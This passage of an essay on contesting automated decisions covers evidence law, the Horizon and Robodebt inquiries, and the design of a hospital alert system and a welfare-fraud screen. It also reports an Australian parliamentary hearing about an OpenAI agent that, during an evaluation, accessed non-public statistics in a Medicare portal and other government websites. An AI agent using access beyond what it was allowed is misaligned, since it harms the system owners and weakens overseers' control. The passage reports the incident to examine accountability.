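Access to code is useful only to people who can afford to have an expert read it. According to Roth, TrueAllele has 170,000 lines of code. An expert reading ten lines an hour would need 17,000 hours, or about eight and a half working years, to finish. She would have to concentrate on the parts most likely to matter, and being able to run the program would help her find them.

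Even a thorough review may not settle an individual case. In earlier New Jersey litigation, *State v. Chun*, an expert found 19,500 errors in the code of the Alcotest 7110, a breath tester. He thought nine of them could affect a reading, but he couldn't say with reasonable certainty that any had produced a false one. The reviewing court therefore didn't exclude the results, though the state's Supreme Court required changes to the program for future use. To find out whether an error had affected a particular driver's reading, someone would have to run the recorded measurements through a corrected version of the program and compare the readings. This requires the kind of decision record described earlier.

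The complainants in Stewart's survey needed evidence about an organisation's system, and organisations can need such evidence too. In *Skatteforvaltningen v Solo Capital*, the Danish tax authority, SKAT, sued in the English High Court to recover about £1.4 billion in dividend-tax refunds, claiming that false statements in the applications had induced it to pay. The court rejected the claim in October 2025. It found that SKAT's checks on applications had been almost non-existent and that SKAT had not shown that the alleged misrepresentations misled it.

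A bank that automates its lending decisions could have the same difficulty. Suppose a borrower earns £30,000 but claims to earn £60,000, and the bank later accuses him of deceiving it. The bank would have to show that its software used the false figure and that the true one would have changed the result. It can easily show this if it has the three-input model and the borrower's other details, because £60,000 gives a score of 620 and £30,000 gives 560. If the bank had kept only the approval letter, it might not be able to show that his lie made any difference.

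### Who has to prove that the software worked?

English courts presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it wasn't. This presumption saves time in a dispute about an ordinary till receipt, but it is much harder on a defendant who has no access to the computer, because whoever runs it usually has the evidence of any fault.

Until 2000, English law required a party in a criminal case to show that a computer had been working properly before using its records as evidence. Parliament repealed that requirement, leaving courts to presume that the computer was working properly unless there is evidence otherwise. In January 2025, after the Post Office scandal had shown that this presumption could harm defendants, the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether to change the law again.

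The EU's new Product Liability Directive shifts some of this burden onto companies. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products that go on the market after that date. A person who presents a plausible claim for compensation can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The court must protect trade secrets, but if the company fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective.

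Another presumption applies if, even after disclosure, technical complexity makes it excessively difficult for the injured person to prove a defect or its connection with the harm. She then only has to show that the defect or connection is likely. The court will presume it, and the company can try to prove otherwise. This should help people harmed by opaque models, since they won't necessarily have to explain what happened inside the model.

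The loan applicant can't use these rules, because the directive covers death, injury, property damage and loss of data, but not purely financial losses. A patient such as Kathryn might, if a defective risk score led a hospital to stop her medication and this made her ill.

### Proposed Federal Rule 707

In US federal courts, Rule 702 requires an expert's opinion to rest on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied. It is less clear what happens if a party presents an AI system's output without an expert. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) gives the example of a witness who ran a facial recognition program but does not know how it works. Proposed Rule 707 would require such output to meet the same standards as an expert's opinion.

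The committee's revised draft would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. In exceptional circumstances, a court could accept other proof, such as convincing independent tests that found a low error rate. The party using the evidence would also have to give the other side reasonable notice.

The accompanying note suggests that judges should ask, among other things:

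- whether the training data represent the people involved in the case
- which records the system keeps, and whether anyone can reproduce the output
- whether the other side and independent evaluators have access to the system

If nobody can explain how an AI system reached its result, the note advises judges to reject the evidence in most cases. A party could still persuade the judge to admit it by having an expert describe how the system learned and show that it makes few errors. The committee acknowledges that the inability to cross-examine the system would remain a concern, and suggests warning jurors not to assume that output is reliable because a machine produced it.

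Some commenters thought the proposal was premature because few parties had yet tried to use AI evidence in this way. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied that it was already happening, especially in criminal cases. Another objection was that the rule would encourage parties to do without experts. Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* quotes Roth's answer that "the status quo already allows this".

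The rule isn't in force and may never be. According to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish the first draft, with the Justice Department dissenting, and public comment ran from August 2025 to February 2026. On 7 May 2026 the committee revised the draft but decided not to send it forward. The new version would need another round of public comment. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect.

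Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) reports that the expert panellists who addressed the committee on 15 October 2026 struggled to distinguish "AI-generated" conclusions from the results of ordinary software. A scoring formula like the bank's could come from a learning algorithm or from an employee with a spreadsheet, and the applicant would need to question it either way. Roth's earlier suggestion to cover "computer-generated conclusions" would avoid this problem. By 3 November, officials were "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI rules project, according to Overley's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026).

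Ontario may require parties who use AI-generated evidence to disclose the system, its training methods and the prompts. The province's Civil Rules Committee has sent a proposal for this to the Attorney General. The Legal 500's *New Civil Procedure Rules For AI-Generated Evidence Arriving Soon* (2026), by a member of the subcommittee that worked on the proposal, reported in November that approval was still pending. During the consultation, the Toronto Lawyers' Association had argued that existing rules could already deal with such evidence.

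### What inquiries can ask

A court usually considers only what it needs to decide a dispute between particular parties, but a public inquiry can investigate why an organisation adopted a system, who knew it was failing, and why it stayed in use. The best-known examples, the Post Office Horizon and Robodebt inquiries, concerned conventional software, not machine learning.

Horizon was an accounting system that Fujitsu supplied to the Post Office. When it showed money missing from a branch, the Post Office often blamed the sub-postmaster, the self-employed person who ran it. British courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon. A defendant who suspected a software error had little chance of proving it, because the Post Office and Fujitsu had the technical records.

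In 2019 the High Court ruled, in a case brought by Alan Bates and hundreds of other sub-postmasters, that errors in the Horizon software could cause apparent shortfalls in branch accounts and had done so. The ruling settled the question about the software but left much unknown about the people responsible. Gareth Jenkins, a Fujitsu engineer whose evidence had helped the Post Office prosecute people, didn't testify because the Post Office chose not to call him.

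The public inquiry under Sir Wyn Williams could call any witness it needed. It questioned Jenkins for four days in 2024, and also questioned executives, lawyers and investigators. The first volume of its final report, published in July 2025, concluded that some Post Office employees had known, or at least should have known, that the original version of Horizon could produce errors, a finding that no test of the software could have established.

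In Robodebt, the Australian government used tax records to look for people who had received too much in benefits. The records showed annual income, but entitlement depended on income in each fortnight, so the system spread the annual figure evenly over the year. Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits. The system attributed A$1,000 of income to every fortnight, including those when she had none, and could calculate that she owed money.

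Anyone who knew the rule could see what was wrong with it, but it was harder to find out how the government had come to use it. Deanna Amato challenged her debt in the Federal Court, but the government conceded in 2019 that the debt was unlawful, so officials didn't have to explain themselves at a trial. The Royal Commission under Catherine Holmes later examined officials' emails and questioned officials and ministers. Its 2023 report described how the scheme went ahead despite 2014 advice from government lawyers that the method didn't comply with the law.

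Inquiries are poorly suited to someone who needs a decision changed, because they are slow, expensive and rare. The Horizon inquiry began about two decades after the first prosecutions. A UK statutory inquiry also cannot rule on anyone's civil or criminal liability. The loan applicant won't get an inquiry into her refusal, but a regulator investigating thousands of similar refusals could use the same methods and ask for the bank's emails about false debts as well as its model.

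### OpenAI at an Australian parliamentary hearing

On 6 October 2026, the Australian parliament's joint select committee on AI questioned OpenAI about an agent that had accessed non-public statistics on 18 June in a portal for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that the company learned of the incident in August and told the government on 10 September by emailing a publicly available address.

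Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, declined to appear and sent the company's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, instead. The committee did not need to question the agent because it could question a senior executive at the company that had built and tested it. Kwon began with an apology and accepted that the company's response had been "not good enough".

Kwon told the committee that OpenAI had delayed contacting the affected organisations because it wanted to understand more of the facts first, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. In KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, he also explains that staff saw the incident as a technical matter, so they wanted to contact their technical counterparts rather than ministers. These answers are useful because they describe mistakes that a company can correct.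 Kwon promised that OpenAI would now notify people before it fully understood an incident. He added that it monitors models in real time during training, which had helped it alert the New South Wales government to another incident within 48 hours.

The hearing was much less informative about what the agent had done. OpenAI said the agent was searching for answers during an evaluation and accessed no personal health records. A committee could test those claims by having independent engineers examine the logs, but not by questioning a strategy officer. The government was still reviewing the incident, including possible breaches of Australian law.

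Kwon also could not guarantee that the list of incidents was complete. OpenAI had confirmed access to data in at least five Australian government websites and knew of no others beyond those already public, but it was still searching about 50 petabytes of data. It was using its own models to help search, so someone should also check how many known incidents those models miss.

Kwon agreed that the Medicare incident might never have come to light if OpenAI hadn't emailed the agency. The committee could question him about it only because OpenAI had found and disclosed it. The government is considering making such reports compulsory, and Kwon said OpenAI would support this.

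## Designing high-stakes systems whose outputs can be questioned

OpenAI was still searching its data for incidents when the Australian committee questioned it. An organisation can avoid some of that work by deciding, before it launches a system, what people will ask about the outputs. This takes six steps:

1. **List who will ask what.** The list should cover the staff who use the output, the people it affects, and anyone who may investigate it later.
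2. **Pick the questions that must have answers before launch.** If nobody can answer one of them, the launch waits.
3. **Name who answers each question, and how fast.** This should be a particular post with a deputy, because a question sent to a whole department can easily go unanswered.
4. **Choose the model and the records to suit the questions.** An organisation that buys the model first may find that it can't give the answers people need.
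5. **Rehearse with real past cases.** Staff answer the questions from the records alone, against the clock. Some of the cases should be ones that went wrong.
6. **Set the condition for switching the system off.** It should name a figure, the person who acts on it, and what staff will use instead.

The steps lead to quite different designs for the two invented systems below.

### A hospital warning system

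A hospital wants software that reads each patient's pulse, oxygen level, blood pressure and test results, and estimates the chance that the patient will need intensive care within 12 hours. If the estimate reaches 15%, the software alerts a nurse.

A nurse responding to an alert has seconds to see what changed, so "Risk up from 6% to 22% since 14:00; oxygen level 70%, previously 96%" is more useful to her than "Risk 22%". She can then check the patient, and may find that the sensor has slipped off his finger. The doctor who arrives a few minutes later will ask about information the software doesn't have, such as a drug that a colleague gave an hour ago and hasn't yet recorded. If a patient dies, the family will ask whether there was an alert and who saw it. The hospital's safety team will ask how many such patients the software misses.

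The hospital decides it must be able to answer all of these questions before launch, though at first it can only estimate the answer to the last one from past cases. The nurse finds the answer on the screen, and the ward's senior doctor answers her colleague. The head of patient safety answers the family within ten days, so the decision record has to include what the screen displayed and when somebody opened the alert.

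For the rehearsal, the hospital replays 60 past cases in a training room, including some with slipped sensors and one in which two patients' blood tests got mixed up. If nurses need three minutes to find out which reading changed, the screen fails the test, however good the model is.

In a typical week, the hospital expects 80 alerts, 16 of them correct, and expects four patients to deteriorate without an alert. It decides to switch the software off if, over four weeks, fewer than one alert in ten is correct or the software misses more than a third of the patients who deteriorate. The chief nurse can switch it off without asking the supplier. Nurses then go back to their paper chart, so they need to stay in practice with it.

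Counting how many alerts were right is hard because if a nurse responds to an alert and the treatment works, the patient never needs intensive care and the alert looks false. The hospital could have doctors judge a sample of alerts. Better still, it could turn the software on in half its wards, chosen at random, and compare how many patients die in each half.

### A welfare-fraud screen

A benefits agency pays 50,000 people and can investigate 200 of them a month. It wants a model to choose whom to investigate.

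No step in this process has to happen in seconds. The investigator asks questions first, because she needs to know what to check. The claimant learns about the case only when a letter arrives, and will then ask what the agency thinks she did wrong, where it got its information, and whether her payments will continue. A tribunal may later ask what evidence there is besides the score. Members of parliament may ask whom the model selects and whether it finds more overpayments than a simpler method would.

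The most important decision in this design is to limit how the agency can use the output. A high score is enough to open a file, but not to stop a payment, and it doesn't count as evidence of fraud. A named caseworker has 14 days to tell the claimant which fact is in doubt, and if he can't, the agency closes the case. He might write, "£700 entered your account on 3 May. Please tell us what it was for." A claimant whose sister sent the money towards a funeral can explain this, which resolves the doubt if the agency accepts her evidence.

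The rehearsal should focus on past claimants who turned out to be right and on people with irregular incomes. A dozen such cases would have exposed the fault in Robodebt's income averaging. Advice workers should play the claimants, because the agency's staff already know what the agency's letters mean.

The agency also chooses the claimants for 50 of the 200 monthly investigations at random. Suppose investigators find overpayments in 10% of the model's cases and 4% of the random ones. The agency then finds about three fewer overpayments a month (50 × 0.06) than if the model had chosen every case. But it learns how much better than chance the model is, and it finds kinds of overpayment that the model misses. It decides to switch the model off if, over a year, investigators find overpayments in the model's cases less than twice as often as in the random ones.

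| | Hospital warning | Fraud screen |
|---|---|---|
| Who asks first about a case | A nurse, trained and on the spot | An investigator, then a citizen with no training |
| Time to answer | Seconds | Up to 14 days |
| What the questioner can check | The patient in front of her | Her own bank account and memory |
| If no answer comes | Staff use their own judgement | The agency closes the case |
| Reason to game the system | Little | Strong for a few claimants |
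| What replaces the system | A paper chart | Random selection |

### Must people be able to read the model?

Both designs leave open what kind of model to use. In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that high-stakes decisions should use models that people can read. She reasoned that an explanation of an opaque model only approximates it and can be wrong without anyone noticing, and that a readable model often predicts about as well as an opaque one, especially from tables of meaningful data such as incomes and ages.

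The German Credit results support her second premise, because logistic regression, which people can read, was only one percentage point less accurate than the best model. That difference amounts to two of the 200 test applicants and could easily be due to chance.

Fazelpour (2024), in *Disciplining deliberation*, explains why readability may cost nothing. Requiring it rules out some models, so the best readable model can't be more accurate than the best model overall. But many models usually come close to the best. Take all those whose error is at most a small amount ε above the minimum:

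accurate models = { h : error(h) ≤ lowest error + ε }

Requiring a readable model adds more than ε to the error only if no readable model has an error within ε of the lowest. If the lowest error is 10% and ε is one percentage point, a readable model with an error of 10.8% is close enough. Fazelpour concludes that it would be a mistake to assume that readability reduces accuracy before looking for such a model.

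An interpretable model may be less accurate than a black box, especially at recognising images. Rudin's supporters can reply that the developer should at least have to look for an interpretable model and report any gap in accuracy. This is a reasonable demand for the fraud screen, whose inputs are columns in a table. Her first premise is also disputed. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even approximate explanations can make clinicians and AI more accurate together.

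### Tested accuracy in medicine

In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, London (2019) disagrees with Rudin about medicine. He points out that doctors prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for nearly a century without understanding how it worked. In a passage quoted in *"Just" accuracy?*, he writes that "decisions that are atheoretic, associationist, and opaque are commonplace in medicine". He sees no reason to demand more of a model than good evidence that it works, if that is enough for a drug. *The Allure of Simplicity* calls this a consistency argument because it holds models to the same standards of evidence as other medical interventions.

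The strongest objection is that a model can be accurate about the wrong thing. *Beyond Model Interpretability* (Smart and Kasirzadeh, 2024) discusses an algorithm that US hospitals used to decide which patients should get extra care. It predicted what patients would cost and treated this as a measure of how much care they needed, so it underestimated how sick Black patients were. Even a perfect prediction of cost wouldn't have fixed this. London could reply that the hospitals ran the wrong test and that a trial measuring patients' health would have revealed the problem, which is a good reply where someone can run such a trial.

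Often nobody can answer questions about a system's output. Lazar, in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, says that opaque medicine is tolerable because researchers can test treatments in randomised trials, patients have good reason to trust their doctors, and doctor and patient both want the patient to get better. A hospital warning system meets these conditions fairly well. A system that screens claims for fraud doesn't, because a claimant and an agency trying to recover money from her want different things.

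Some medical decisions also fail Lazar's test. If the hospital used its risk estimates to decide who gets the last intensive-care bed, patients would be competing with each other. *"Just" accuracy?* argues that procedural fairness requires explanations when doctors allocate scarce resources. According to *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, families who dispute the withdrawal of treatment often don't know whether the reason was futility or rationing. They couldn't find this out from a more accurate prognosis.

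Comparing models by accuracy alone also creates a practical problem, because patients benefit only if staff act on the alerts. Suppose that out of 100 deteriorating patients, an opaque model raises an alert for 85 and a readable one for 80. If staff respond in time to 85% of the opaque model's alerts and 95% of the readable model's, they reach about 72 patients with the opaque model and 76 with the readable one. If they respond in time to 90% of the alerts from either model, they reach more patients with the opaque one, about 76 compared with 72. Fazelpour argues more generally that using a somewhat less accurate model can lead to more accurate decisions. The hospital therefore has to test each model with its nurses.

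### Inscrutability as a choice

Kroll (2018) argues in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability* that people who call a system inscrutable should instead examine why people built it and judged it good enough to use. A reviewer can do this without following the model's arithmetic. She can ask who set the requirements, what alternatives they considered, why they rejected them, and how they know the system does what they wanted. Kroll calls it malpractice if nobody thought about these questions.

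Engineers of aircraft and medical devices already write "assurance cases", documents meant to convince a sceptical expert that a system works as intended. This kind of review can catch faults that an accuracy test misses. In Kroll's example, a lender's model might learn that well-dressed borrowers tend to repay. A reviewer should reject the model even if the correlation is strong, because good clothes don't make anyone creditworthy and applicants could dress up.

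A claimant can't learn from even an excellent assurance case whether her own letter rests on somebody else's bank account. Kroll argues against making individual explanations the main remedy, because they leave out effects on whole groups and because a wrong answer can come with a plausible explanation. But he also wants organisations to check inputs and outputs and to be able to reproduce results, and he notes that existing laws let people correct errors in individual decisions. His argument is best read as adding to an organisation's duties. The agency should be able to justify the screen as a whole and also tell the claimant about the £700.

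### What the powerful owe the public

Lazar's own argument, which doesn't depend on accuracy, is that good results aren't enough to justify power over other people. Those who hold such power must also have the right to exercise it and follow proper procedures, and the public must be able to tell whether they meet both conditions.

To support the last premise, he imagines a town that appoints 1,000 litter constables through a secret computer draw and keeps no record. The next day a constable orders a passer-by to pick up some litter. She cannot find out whether he is really a constable, so it is hard to see why his order should give her any reason to obey, and the town's attempt to give him authority has failed.

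The agency therefore owes an explanation mainly to the political community, and only partly to the claimant. It must be able to explain every case in terms that a reasonably competent citizen can follow, though it doesn't have to do so unasked. Critics object that human officials can't fully explain their decisions either. Lazar replies that officials can show what evidence they used, which procedure they followed and who authorised them without understanding their own minds.

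Pamuk argues in *Beyond Transparency* that Lazar's standards are too procedural. Her best example is England's 2020 exam algorithm, which wasn't machine learning. The education secretary had authorised it, it followed rules, and it didn't discriminate on legally protected grounds. People were furious anyway, because good students at large state schools lost the most, and two senior officials resigned. People could trace those losses to the government's decision to prevent grade inflation and keep to past averages.

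Pamuk concludes that officials should publicly justify the whole system, including its aims and who gains and loses from it. Lazar could accept most of this, since he also says power must serve justified ends and designers' value judgements should be on the public record. But Pamuk's example shows that a list of procedures wouldn't have been enough. The agency should also publish how many people the screen selects in each district and income group, and how many of them had done nothing wrong.

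Evidence could help settle the dispute for both designs. The hospital can justify an opaque model if a trial on its wards shows that more patients survive with it than with a readable one. The agency has no comparable benefit to offer the people it investigates, so it should use a readable model unless it can show that one would miss a great deal of fraud.

### Letting professionals argue with the tool

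If a nurse thinks an alert is wrong, she shouldn't have to file a complaint. *Shaping Our Tools* (2020) argues that doctors, lawyers and other professionals should be able to question and correct a system while they work with it. It calls this contestability, and takes three principles from Hirsch and colleagues, who designed a machine-learning tool that assesses psychotherapists:

- Introduce the tool in stages, with expert users who can improve it.
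- Let users trace a summary score down to whatever it rests on.
- Let users record disagreement, and watch for overall effects that could harm vulnerable people.

On the ward, a nurse could tap the 22%, see the oxygen reading and mark it "sensor off". If 40 nurses did this in a month, the hospital would know it needed better sensors.

*Shaping Our Tools* also says that the professionals should set the thresholds. Suppose that lowering the alert threshold from 15% to 10% would raise weekly alerts from 80 to 160 and catch 18 deteriorating patients instead of 16. Ward staff are better placed than the supplier to judge whether catching two more patients is worth 78 more false alarms.

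Hirsch and colleagues worried that managers would use their tool as a crude way to grade therapists, and a hospital could misuse its log of disagreements in the same way. A model that learned from every correction would keep changing, and nobody could say later which version had raised an alert, so the hospital should collect the corrections and apply them in dated updates. The evidence for contestable design is also thin. *Shaping Our Tools* describes it as a research agenda and says that studies haven't settled whether explanations lead to better decisions.

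### What people want besides an explanation

The claimant can't tap on her score. Keküllüoğlu and colleagues, who built the chatbot for patients like Kathryn, call their approach "answerability by design". They held interviews and focus groups about the answers people want in health, finance and government, but their paper doesn't report what the participants said. It cites Lyons and colleagues, who found that people value having a voice, a place to challenge a decision, and the chance to provide new information.

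They suggest that someone in Kathryn's position might want an apology, a changed decision, compensation, or a promise to change the algorithm so it doesn't harm others in the same way. If it is too late to change the decision, their design goes straight to a remedy. This fits the hospital case, because the hospital can't undo a missed warning. The family may care less about which reading the software ignored than about whether the hospital admits the failure and fixes it.

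Their design also lets an organisation refuse to change a decision because the change would cost too much. The agency shouldn't have that option, since it owes the claimant any benefit she is legally entitled to. Whoever answers her needs the authority to do more than explain. For example, the caseworker could, without asking a manager, restore payments and refund up to £500 in costs caused by a delay.

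### Openness and gaming

If the agency announced that it looks for deposits above £500, a dishonest claimant could arrange to receive two payments of £300. Lazar accepts that secrecy is sometimes justified, but replies that the agency can explain the full system to the public's representatives in private. A parliamentary committee or an auditor could see the weights, while the claimant learns which deposit is in doubt. One letter reveals little about the model. An advice group that collected hundreds might work out the pattern, but every claimant would still have some chance of being investigated at random.

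Honest people also change their behaviour when they learn what counted against someone. Pamuk discusses a US policy, announced in March 2025, under which the State Department uses AI to look for support for terrorist groups in foreign students' social media posts. If it told a student which phrases had led to the loss of her visa, other students would avoid those phrases, even in lawful political speech. Pamuk has a similar worry about child protection, where a parent told to move house or accept treatment would hardly dare refuse, even if the advice made no sense to her. An agency should therefore be reluctant to use lawful private behaviour as an input at all.

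Publishing a system's data and methods doesn't guarantee accountability either. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania released much of the data and the methods behind a tool that scores the risk to children, and commissioned outside evaluations. Researchers still disagree about whether the tool is racially biased. Pamuk objects that officials haven't defended their choices in a public forum that reaches the families most affected.

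### Detail and other people's privacy

The disputed fact may come from somebody other than the claimant. Suppose a neighbour tells the agency that the claimant's partner has moved in. The claimant needs to know that the agency thinks a second adult has lived at her address since March, because otherwise she can't show that her partner lives elsewhere. She doesn't need the neighbour's name. If the neighbour's honesty becomes important, the tribunal can question him and decide how much she may learn.

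Figures about groups can identify people. If only three people in a village claim a disability benefit and the agency reports that it investigated all three, their neighbours can tell who was investigated. The agency should combine small groups before publishing the figures, and give the full figures to an auditor.

### Speed and review

A nurse can't spend several minutes reviewing an alert while a patient struggles to breathe, so the hospital has to do most of its reviewing at other times, by rehearsing before launch and checking a sample of alerts every week. It can also limit what an alert triggers automatically. Calling a doctor does little harm if the alert is false, but starting a dangerous drug might hurt the patient, so the doctor should make that decision.

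The agency may claim that it needs to act fast, for instance when a gang is using stolen identities to collect benefits. It could then hold a payment for 48 hours, after which the money goes out unless an investigator has found evidence. That way, an overworked office can't prolong the delay by failing to look at the file.

### When the cause lies outside the model

Sometimes a correct answer about one case leaves out the most important cause. In the US health-care example, a Black patient's care cost on average $1,800 less per year than that of a white patient with the same number of chronic conditions. Suppose one such Black patient asks why she didn't get extra help. The hospital could truthfully reply that her costs were too low, and that it would have selected her if her care had cost $1,800 more. She still wouldn't know why her care had cost less than that of equally sick patients.

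Smart and Kasirzadeh would add a "socio-structural explanation" of how social conditions contributed to the output. Black patients cost less because they had worse access to care, and the algorithm treated their lower costs as a sign of better health.

They illustrate the idea with a teacher who decides in advance to give only one A. Mary writes an original and thoughtful exam and gets the A. Her good work doesn't fully explain the grade, because another student could have written an equally thoughtful exam and received a B. A full explanation has to include the teacher's rule and how Mary's classmates did.

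The fraud screen could easily have a similar fault. Suppose two districts each have 1,000 claimants, and the agency has overpaid 4% of the claimants in each. In the past it investigated 400 people in the north and 100 in the south, so it found 16 overpayments in the north and four in the south. A model trained on these findings would rate northern claimants as four times as risky. If a northern claimant asked why the model chose her, an analyst could correctly say that her district counted against her. The analyst might not know that the districts' ratings differed because the agency had investigated more people in the north.

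Running the model again with her details changed wouldn't reveal this. Someone has to ask how the agency collected its data and why it chose this target for the model, so both questions belong on the list in the first step. Answering them requires knowledge of society that many developers don't have, and Smart and Kasirzadeh accept that such explanations aren't useful in every case. When they are useful, they can suggest a different remedy. The agency could train its next model on the random investigations, which should find overpayments in about 4% of cases in both districts. The hospitals couldn't give Black patients equal access to care by changing an algorithm, but they could make it predict illness instead of spending.
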